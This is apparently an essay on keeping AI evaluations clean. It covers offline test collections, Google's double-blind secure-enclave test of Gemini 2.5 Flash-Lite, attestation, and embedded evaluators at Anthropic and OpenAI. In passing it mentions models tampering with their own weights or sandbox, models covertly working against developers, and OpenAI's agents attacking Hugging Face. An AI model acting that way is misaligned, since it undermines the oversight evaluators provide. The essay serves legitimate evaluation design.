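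Offline collections take a lot of work to build. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is an offline version of BrowseComp with 100,195 collected documents. Fourteen student annotators spent over 400 hours checking the evidence, and only 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. The rest were removed because OpenAI's o3 model found no usable evidence, a page would not download, or the question failed the human check. The remaining questions may be easier than the original set, since their evidence was easier to find. *UniACE* (2026) later used two AI agents to search the live web for sources for the missing questions.

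An offline score also measures a different system from the one customers use. Searching the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search tool and 70.1% with a more advanced one. A sensible compromise is to compare models on offline content and run a smaller live test to estimate how they perform on the real web. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

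Giving each run its own account and access keys, and canceling them afterward, prevents runs from leaving traces for each other through a shared online account. If 100 agents log in to the same email or code-hosting account, each can read what the others left there, even if their sandboxes are clean. Setting up separate accounts is mostly administrative work, but some services limit the number of accounts or require a verified identity for each. Where separate accounts are impossible, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modeling the connection or counting the linked runs as one unit. Under the second approach, 100 agents sharing ten accounts would count as 10 observations.

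Finally, the evaluator should log everything a run writes outside its sandbox. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" for operations and resources that could still matter after a run ends. Each entry gives the action, the system responsible, an identifier such as a job number, the status when the run stopped, what could still change, and how it could reach another run. For example, if an agent submits a form on a website, the entry stays open until the evaluator confirms whether the submission went through and whether later agents can see it.

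An empty record does not prove that nothing escaped, because the recording tools may miss something. *AgentCanary* (2026) therefore records the processes an agent starts, the files it changes and the network connections it opens, rather than relying only on the agent's own report. *AgentS4D* (2026) sends the web, mail and messaging traffic its tasks require through controlled services or separate projects for each run, which record requests and their side effects. Its containers can still reach the open internet, so the evaluator would need another log to detect connections outside those services and projects.

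These logs take up storage and review time, but they let evaluators recheck old results when they learn of a new leak. NIST, the US standards institute, cites SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark whose public logs let outsiders assess how much a loophole involving Git history had affected its leaderboard. However, a public log can expose test questions and successful solutions to later agents. NIST suggests sharing solution write-ups only on request, and evaluators could handle full transcripts the same way.

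## Google's double-blind test of a Gemini model in a secure enclave

A provider receives every prompt sent to its API, so it can see the test questions even if the transcripts are kept private. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but providers rarely hand over their weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

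On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind test of a Gemini model. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents.

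The pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated both evaluations.

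### How an enclave proves what it is running

An untrustworthy cloud company could read a customer's data in memory, or run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. An enclave should prevent both. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the operating system's kernel can't access an enclave's memory, and that the hardware disables debugging features that could monitor or alter the program.

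The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at startup and destroys at shutdown. It also derives a signing key from permanent secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from genuine hardware.

For remote attestation, the enclave has to record which software it is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A common way to link these measurements is

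mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ softwareᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any layer changes every later value. The chip signs the measurements along with a random number from the evaluator, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup. If the evaluator encrypts data with that key, only the enclave described in the report should be able to decrypt it.

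A hash only identifies a piece of software. To know what the software does, the evaluator also needs its source code and a build process that always produces an identical file. The evaluator, or someone the evaluator trusts, can then rebuild the software and check that the hash matches. Nobody outside the chipmaker can do this for the processor's lowest-level code, because that code is closed-source.

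The measurements describe the software as it loaded. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. Detecting such tampering would require repeated measurements during the run. They also note that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave issues its report.

### The test step by step

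By itself, an enclave protects one customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind test, the provider and the evaluator also need protection from each other, so each has to approve what the other runs. Trask and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
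2. Each side requests an attestation report and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It sends nothing if they differ.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark.
4. The provider uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and test code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
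5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it.
6. The enclave releases the results to whichever side, or both, the parties chose in advance.

The code review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. A hidden part might multiply two matrices, for example, but couldn't open a network connection. The evaluator could then approve code without reading all of it.

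The pilot ran in Google Cloud's Confidential Space, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. Google's server software communicated with other software on the machine through a local channel.

In Trask and colleagues' general design, only aggregate results leave the enclave before it shuts down. In AVERI's evaluation, the model's full answers also left the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Human graders can catch mistakes that an automatic grader would miss, but AVERI now has to protect any dangerous answers it took out of the enclave.

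### Results and costs

The partners published no safety score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale quantitative results. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organizations can complete such a test, but it gives the public no information about the model's safety. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other AI companies.

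Google also took a smaller risk with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite than it would have with its best model. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family. The model was over a year old by the time of the pilot, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* compares two newer generations.

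Larger models would need a more complicated setup. At two bytes per weight, an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold at most 40 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 such GPUs. The enclave would then have to cover all of them and encrypt the connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. The overhead can be higher for tests that use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal values. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33–38% when it ran these tools in Tinfoil's enclaves.

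Evaluations like this may take more of people's time than computing time. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used the public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for secrets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Approval presumably takes much longer when the model and the questions are secret. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck.

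### Whether earlier use could affect the answers

The enclave gives strong protection against data left over from before the test. It uses a new memory key each time and encrypts anything written to disk with keys that exist only in its protected memory. After shutdown, those keys are gone, so a later enclave can't read the old data. Information from an earlier test could have reached AVERI's test only if somebody uploaded it again or the approved software fetched it from elsewhere.

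State could still have carried over from one prompt to the next while the enclave was running. Google's server software might have kept a prompt cache, for example, and Trask and colleagues don't describe a reset between prompts. This probably didn't change the answers, because a prompt cache affects only speed, apart from rounding, and Google had no obvious reason to add a memory feature. But AVERI could not inspect all the code, so attestation doesn't prove that each prompt ran without state from earlier ones.

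An evaluator could check whether earlier prompts affect later answers by running the same prompts in different orders, or by dividing them among several newly started enclaves. Using a new enclave for every prompt would be safer still, but the provider would have to load the model's weights each time.

An enclave can keep data between sessions. Four weeks after the pilot, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced persistent memory for the company's own protected cloud service. Evaluators therefore need to know what an enclave's software stores, as well as whether the hardware protects it.

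### Whether customers get the model that AVERI tested

Google knew that the enclave was for a safety test, and it chose which weights to upload. It couldn't tailor individual answers by reading the prompts, but it could have supplied an unusually cautious model. AVERI would then have measured the wrong refusal rate. There is no sign that Google did this, but the enclave wouldn't have revealed it.

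Attestation could help if it covered the weights. Trask and colleagues describe measurements that run from the firmware up to the application, with the weights arriving afterward. The paper doesn't describe a hash of the weights or any comparison with the public service. Tinfoil says one benefit for auditors is knowing that they are testing the correct weights, but for a commercial model, the enclave would also have to sign a hash of the weights it loaded, and the public service would have to run in enclaves that report the same hash.

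Ristea and Mavroudis propose something close to this. The provider would commit to the weights and serving configuration when an enclave starts, and the enclave would sign every answer with a key tied to that configuration. A customer could then check that an answer came from the system an auditor had tested. Any change to the configuration would change the enclave's report, so customers could also detect later changes made under the same model name. The provider would have to cooperate, and Ristea and Mavroudis say the key management needed at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI systems. Auditors would also have to decide which updates warrant a new test, because even a harmless one would change the report.

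Matching weights would not be enough if the rest of the system differed. Trask and colleagues list Google's Gemini software, PySyft and Nvidia's attestation tools, but don't mention the system prompts and filters in Google's customer products. The hardware may differ too. *Gemini 2 5 Flash Lite Model Card* states that Google trained the model on its own TPU chips. If Google also serves customers from TPUs, rounding could make the TPUs' answers differ slightly from those of the Nvidia GPU in the pilot.

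It isn't clear which version AVERI tested, because Trask and colleagues give only the general name, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google released the stable version in July 2025 and later introduced an improved version, also called 2.5 Flash-Lite, in *Continuing to bring you our latest models*.

AVERI could get some evidence of whether the enclave and the public API run the same model without new hardware. It could send the same non-secret prompts to both, using ordinary accounts for the API, and compare the answers with a two-sample test. A close match would make it likely that the models were the same, provided that Google didn't recognize the prompts.

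### Who could still learn the prompts

The design most reduces the outward risk, that test questions will reach the provider's logs or training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues, which they read as finding strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of 31 models. An evaluator can reuse the questions on the next model after a successful enclave test, whereas an ordinary API test leaves the evaluator unsure whether they are still secret.

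How much AVERI can rely on this depends largely on Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation reports. Running the cloud is the least worrying of these roles, because enclaves are designed to protect data from the cloud company. Faking a report would normally require the chipmaker's help or a stolen key.

Google's role in attestation weakens that protection. If an evaluator relies on Google's signature without checking the chipmakers' evidence, Google could in principle sign a false report by itself, and the evaluator might then send the prompts to a machine that wasn't a secure enclave. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation offers no protection from a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Google did not have that much control, since Intel and Nvidia made the chips, but Trask and colleagues acknowledge that its role meant AVERI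 had to trust it more.

An independent body could reduce this dependence by verifying the chipmakers' signatures directly. Using another company's cloud would also help. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft Azure, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the hardware. The trial relied on Microsoft and Nvidia to verify the enclave, although according to its write-up, anyone could run the verification service. However, a provider may be reluctant to put its most valuable weights in a rival's data center, even encrypted.

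There were also two gaps in the software checks:

- Google did not rebuild Gemini to run entirely on open-source components, because that would have taken too much engineering work. Some proprietary code therefore remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. The source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and the build pipeline has external validation.

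Hidden code could leak the prompts only if it also got past the enclave's limits on outgoing data. A leak therefore seems unlikely, but this conclusion relies partly on Google's word rather than the full technical proof the design is meant to provide.

Enclaves can also have flaws that nobody knows about during a test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that use side channels (clues such as timing), active interference and memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. Once researchers find a flaw, evaluators can reject reports from the affected software versions. This protects later tests, but not prompts that have already leaked.

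Finally, the evaluator's report to the provider may reveal something about the prompts. If AVERI reported only the number of failures among 100 prompts, that number would have 101 possible values and convey at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, which is less than one letter in standard computer text. A written description of the failures could reveal much more, such as the subjects of the questions and the kinds of wording that made the model fail. Evaluators who want to reuse their prompts have to weigh this risk against giving the provider enough detail to fix the problems.

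### Attested audits and zero-knowledge proofs

Outsiders cannot verify a score from Google's pilot. AVERI did not publish one, and if it had, the public would have had to trust its grading, which took place outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues work on this problem by running benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They aim to make results verifiable while keeping the model and the test data confidential.

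If grading also took place inside an enclave, the enclave could sign a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, benchmark and grading code. Anyone could then check that the model got that score on that benchmark. The evaluator would have to use automatic grading, though, and the signature would confirm only that the grader ran as written, not that its grades were accurate.

A provider can use zero-knowledge proofs to show which computation it ran without relying on a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. For each prompt x, it returns an answer y and a proof that y = f(W, x), where W is the committed weights and f is the model's computation. The evaluator can check the proof without learning W.

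Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose part of the model multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and the provider gives the result as C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes n³ individual multiplications. The evaluator can instead choose a random column of n numbers, r, and check whether

A(Br) = Cr.

This check takes only 3n² multiplications, or about 1,365 times fewer when n is 4,096. If C is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/p. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks on committed values, so the evaluator doesn't need to see the matrices.

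Only the evaluator saves work, however, because the provider has to prove the calculations in every layer for every token, which takes far more computing than producing the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis say these methods are being actively researched. According to *Attestable Audits*, enclaves can give similar guarantees that a computation ran correctly. Their overhead is much lower, but evaluators have to trust the chipmaker.

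Zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful for checking that testers and customers get the same model. If every customer's answer came with a proof tied to the same public commitment, the provider couldn't secretly use different weights for testers. The proof would cover filters and system prompts only if the provider included them in the commitment.

These proofs do little to keep the questions secret, because the provider ordinarily has to read the prompt to compute the answer and the proof. A proof that an answer is correct also can't show that the provider didn't keep a copy of the prompt. Private information retrieval is similarly limited, because it hides which answers an auditor reads but not the questions.

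### What a no-logging contract can still do

An evaluator can also ask the provider to promise by contract not to log prompts. Isaac and colleagues say that such contracts and zero-logging systems have long kept outside prompts confidential. Evaluators usually can't verify that their prompts stayed confidential, because a copy in a debugging file or training dataset may leave no visible sign. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

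The risk of a leak also grows as evaluators reuse their questions. If each test had an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak in 20 tests would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). An enclave can reduce the risk in each test, but flaws in its software or hardware could affect many tests at once.

Unlike an enclave, a contract can limit what the provider does with the evaluator's report, forbid the provider from training on close imitations of the reported failures, and give the evaluator a legal remedy after a breach. It can also cover tests of the ordinary public service, with the filters and system prompts that customers get.

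For a routine refusal test with easily replaced questions, the public API and a no-logging contract are probably the better choice. An enclave is worth the extra legal work and code review when the questions are dangerous, classified or expensive to write. Even then, the evaluator should send some less sensitive questions through the public API, because testing only in the enclave can't show what customers receive.

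## What companies and standards promised evaluators in 2026

Evaluators depend on what the provider has agreed to do, whether they use a public API, a no-logging contract or a secure enclave. In 2026, companies, governments and evaluators published several documents on how outside testing should work. These cover access, independence and reporting in some detail, but they largely omit whether anything carries over into a new session from earlier ones.

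### What the documents cover

*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, is an open letter with more than 100 signatories about embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. The table compares these two documents with OpenAI's May playbook and the executive summary of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

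| Subject | OpenAI playbook | International Network guidance | AI Evaluator Forum letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account memory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Caches | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Configuration changes | Evaluators should report the tested system and any change in test setup | Evaluators should record the model version, provider and known serving details | Not mentioned | Findings should lapse when key assumptions no longer hold |
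| Same treatment for testers and customers | Only a baseline test through an interface that customers use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only a general call to protect audit criteria from gaming |
| How long the provider keeps test data | Not mentioned | Noted as something that differs between providers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of faults by the provider | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Evaluators should assess significant incidents of real-world harm | Serious incidents should trigger a review |

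The gaps exist partly because the documents have different purposes. The network's guidance covers automated tests, which usually run through an API, where account memory rarely matters. OpenAI lists memory as part of the harness (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) but doesn't discuss what a product remembers about an account. An evaluator could follow all four documents and still test on an account that holds old memories.

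Most of the duties in the table also fall on the evaluator. An API customer can record the model name, the date and perhaps a backend label, but cannot record a routing change the provider didn't announce.

The International Network warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for example because of a software bug. It advises evaluators to try some exploratory questions first and check that the results roughly match published scores, but it suggests using only two to five. With five questions, a model with 80% accuracy would get fewer than four right 26% of the time, and one whose accuracy had fallen to 60% would still get at least four right 34% of the time. An evaluator would need about 500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%.

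The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has broader requirements. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Leftover memory threatens internal validity because the result may come from a flaw in the setup, and special treatment of testers threatens external validity because the result may not hold for customers. An unannounced update can make a result impossible to reproduce. A provider could hardly help evaluators meet these requirements without tracking its own memory features, routing and updates.

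### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. As the levels rise, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from judging mostly a particular system to examining the whole organization. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1, recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies, and describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

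A provider might claim that it routes testers' requests like everyone else's. At AAL-1, an auditor might ask for a written statement and compare answers from declared tester accounts and ordinary accounts. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the routing rules and interview the engineers. But a provider that kept a second set of rules could deceive auditors at either level, so a report that finds equal treatment should also state its assurance level.

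The paper also recommends that findings carry explicit conditions and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A refusal rate might be valid only for one model version, system prompt and filter version. If the provider replaced the filter, the published rate would expire immediately, without anyone having to prove that the new filter behaved differently.

### What embedded evaluators could settle

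Several companies promised deeper access after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest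 banks.

This kind of access could settle questions that outside tests can't:

- An outsider has to infer from a chatbot's answers whether a deleted memory is still there, and allow for lucky guesses. An insider could search the memory database for the planted fact.
- If a provider sends only recognized test questions to the advertised model, the routing code or request records could reveal it.
- Someone with access to the training data could search it for leaked test questions.
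- An insider could look up whether an account had triggered extra safety checks, which an outsider can only guess at from the refusal rate.

Insiders can still miss things, because they see only the records the company keeps and may not know which system to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, argues that talking with employees helps. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

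The best check would combine outside tests with inside access. An outside evaluator could send questions through ordinary accounts and, after the test, give the request IDs to an embedded evaluator, who would look up which system had answered each request. The provider couldn't have prepared for accounts it hadn't recognized, and it wouldn't have to share its internal records outside the company.

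### Limits on access and publication

OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work focuses on models during training and internal use, according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings. These subjects may well matter more than account memory, but they leave the clean-slate questions open, including whether customers and testers get the same system.

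Critics say the access falls short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The nonprofit Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for a team of six over four months. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

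OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the list. Anthropic makes the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The lack of standards reasonably explains some early restrictions, but not why Altman promised more. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't meet the commitment.

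Short visits are another limitation. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI. In 2025, Anthropic described three overlapping faults that lasted 44 days from the start of the first to the final fix. A six-week visit at a random time in the year would have only about a 24% chance of overlapping with a 44-day fault, so an embedded evaluator would need records from before the visit as well as a view of current systems.

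Companies can also restrict what evaluators publish. According to Сизов, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may comment on whether a redaction was justified. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds considerably broader. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted.

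OpenAI's terms have varied between evaluators. Its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results for internal-only models. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

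Redaction should be less of a problem for clean-slate findings than for findings about research progress, because a finding such as "All 500 test requests went to the declared version" reveals no trade secret. Delay could do more damage than redaction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw, but nobody else can reproduce a routing fault once the provider has fixed it, so the evaluator needs to save dated evidence before reporting it.

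### Accounts, terms of service and safe harbors

Many clean-slate checks need more than one account, for example to compare a cleared account with one that never held the information, or a declared tester with an ordinary customer. Terms of service commonly restrict automated use and attempts to get around account limits, so a script that runs five accounts may break those terms even if every question is harmless.

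Anti-abuse systems make clean-slate evaluations harder, because several scripted accounts can look like a fraud campaign. If the system bans the accounts, the test ends early. If it instead adds safety checks to some of them, the test continues but the comparison is no longer fair.

The provider might also sue for breach of contract or, in some countries, under computer-misuse laws. A lawsuit may be unlikely, but a small nonprofit can't easily afford to defend against one.

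A safe harbor is a law or company promise that protects researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbors only for auditors who follow established best practices. It also warns against creating a liability gap, presumably so that a careless auditor would still be liable for any harm. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, but its letter concerns embedded evaluators, not researchers who test through ordinary accounts.

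Protection from lawsuits won't stop an automatic ban. The evaluator could register the test accounts so that the anti-abuse system leaves them alone, but then the provider would know which accounts belong to a tester. A sealed list would avoid this:

1. Before the test, an accredited evaluator writes down the accounts, adds a long random number, and gives a hash of the whole list to an independent body.
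2. The evaluator runs the test within agreed limits, for example ten accounts and 500 requests a day.
3. Afterward, the evaluator reveals the list and the random number. The provider computes the hash, confirms with the independent body that it matches, and lifts any bans.

The random number keeps anyone who obtains the hash from testing guesses about which accounts are on the list. A fraudster couldn't claim the same protection after being caught, because their accounts wouldn't be on a list made before the test. The system could still ban an account during the test, so the evaluator would need spare accounts and should report any bans. The provider would have to accept some suspicious traffic without knowing its source, which is a real drawback, but the agreed limits would keep it small.

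### Eight guarantees and the evidence for them

Evaluators and providers could put clean-slate guarantees in a testing contract or in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI.

| Guarantee | Evidence the provider should supply |
|---|---|
| The declared configuration stays fixed during the test | A configuration label with every answer |
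| Memory and personalization are off | A count of the tokens the product added to each prompt |
| The provider states who can share a cache | Cached-token counts and a mark on any stored answer |
| Testers get the same routing as customers | A routing record for each request, released after the test |
| Every agent run gets a new sandbox | The sandbox's identifier, creation time and deletion time |
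| The provider deletes test data by a stated date and never trains on it | A list of systems that hold copies, and a deletion record |
| The provider announces changes and faults | Dated notices that give the share of requests affected |
| Evaluators can inspect the logs of their own requests | Read access to those logs, with spot checks by an independent auditor |

All of this evidence comes from the provider, so most of it would support an audit only at the lower assurance levels. It would still help, because the records would contain specific claims that an embedded evaluator, a former employee or a court could later disprove if they were false.

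### Fixed configurations and urgent fixes

A provider should be free to make urgent fixes during a test, as long as it reports the exact time of each fix within a day. No responsible provider will promise to leave a dangerous security hole open for two weeks for a test, and keeping an old version online also takes up servers.

Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 requests over ten days, and the provider tightens a filter after the first 600. The failure rate is 7% before the change and 2% after it. If the provider gives notice of the change, the evaluator can report the two periods separately instead of reporting a combined rate of 5%, which is wrong for both. The standard error for the first 600 requests is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 requests to an unchanged system, so the evaluator loses little precision because of the urgent fix.

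A configuration label is useful only if it distinguishes important changes from routine ones, and OpenAI's system_fingerprint did not. A better label would have two parts, one for the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and one for the hardware and serving software. By default, only a change in the first part would require a new test.

The provider could compute the first part as a hash that includes a secret random string, so nobody could use it to check guesses about the system prompt. The label wouldn't prove that the declared system was running. To verify that, an embedded evaluator would have to compare the label with what was running on the servers, or the model would have to run in an enclave.

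Providers can already declare separate configurations for a test. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final version and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards.

### Memory, caches and sandboxes

Some remembered information, such as ChatGPT's safety summaries, protects users, so OpenAI would have good reason not to let every account switch it off. OpenAI could switch the summaries off only for declared test accounts. If an evaluator tests through an ordinary account, OpenAI could say afterward which answers had used a summary.

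A token count would let the evaluator check for added text without seeing the text itself. If the evaluator sends 200 tokens and the declared system prompt has 3,000, the total should be 3,200. A total of 3,260 would mean the product had added 60 undeclared tokens. The count would not reveal a memory that a filter or router uses without adding it to the prompt, so the provider should also list any such uses.

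The main objection to switching off caches is cost. If prompts share 4,750 of their 5,000 tokens, a server without a cache has to process 20 times as many prompt tokens for each request after the first. Evaluators can usually accept a prompt cache within their own organization, since it mainly affects speed. They should have the provider switch off any cache that returns stored answers and, if the prompts are confidential, insist on separation from other customers.

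A provider can create new sandboxes with less machine time by letting all runs read the same starting files and giving each run its own empty layer for changes. When a run ends, the provider deletes only that layer. This is safe if agents can't alter the shared files and the provider also separates any databases or online accounts that the runs use.

### Equal routing without publishing the safety rules

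Providers have good reasons to route some requests differently. They restrict accounts that look dangerous, test updates on a few customers first, and keep their detection rules secret so attackers can't work around them. A strict ban on special handling would therefore be unrealistic.

The provider could instead disclose after the test which requests it handled differently and how, without revealing the rule that triggered the change. If extra checks began at request 41, the evaluator could analyze the first 40 separately. Attackers could also learn from these records, so the provider might release them only to accredited evaluators.

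An evaluator can't tell from its own records whether other customers got the same treatment. The provider could publish an aggregate figure that reveals nothing about individual customers, such as the share of all requests on the test dates that went to the configuration the evaluator tested. If the share is 97%, the evaluator knows that the result applies to the usual product and that 3% of requests went to other configurations.

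OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, because customers are likely to use it. This makes a test more realistic, but Codex can still behave differently from one account to another.

### Deleting questions while keeping records

Retention limits seem to conflict with open logs. If the provider deletes everything after a week, nobody can investigate a fault discovered a month later. Providers also want to keep prompts for safety monitoring, as Anthropic does for 30 days with its most capable models.

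The provider could avoid most of the conflict by keeping the technical record longer than the text. It could delete the prompts and answers after 30 days but keep the request number, time, configuration label and route for a year. The evaluator would keep a private copy of the questions and answers under the same request numbers. If a fault is discovered six months later, the two sides can then work out which answers it affected.

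During the 30 days, the provider could limit access to automated scanners and a few named employees who handle serious alerts. If even those employees shouldn't see the questions, the evaluator would need something like the secure enclave in Google's pilot.

The ban on training is harder to apply to covert tests, because the provider doesn't know which data to exclude. Covert testers should switch off training on their data wherever an ordinary customer can do so, then reveal the accounts soon after the test. After a ten-day test, they have about 20 days to do this before the first prompts reach the 30-day limit. Until then, the provider can still search for copies and remove them.

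Providers also worry that evaluators will fail to keep the logs secure. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. A provider could reasonably let evaluators read sensitive logs on its premises or through a read-only page, but export only the records of their own requests.

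### Notices of changes and faults

Announcing a planned change in advance is usually easy. With an urgent security fix, attackers could learn about the weakness from an early announcement, so the provider could send a notice after the fix that gives only the time and the part of the system that changed, and add the details later.

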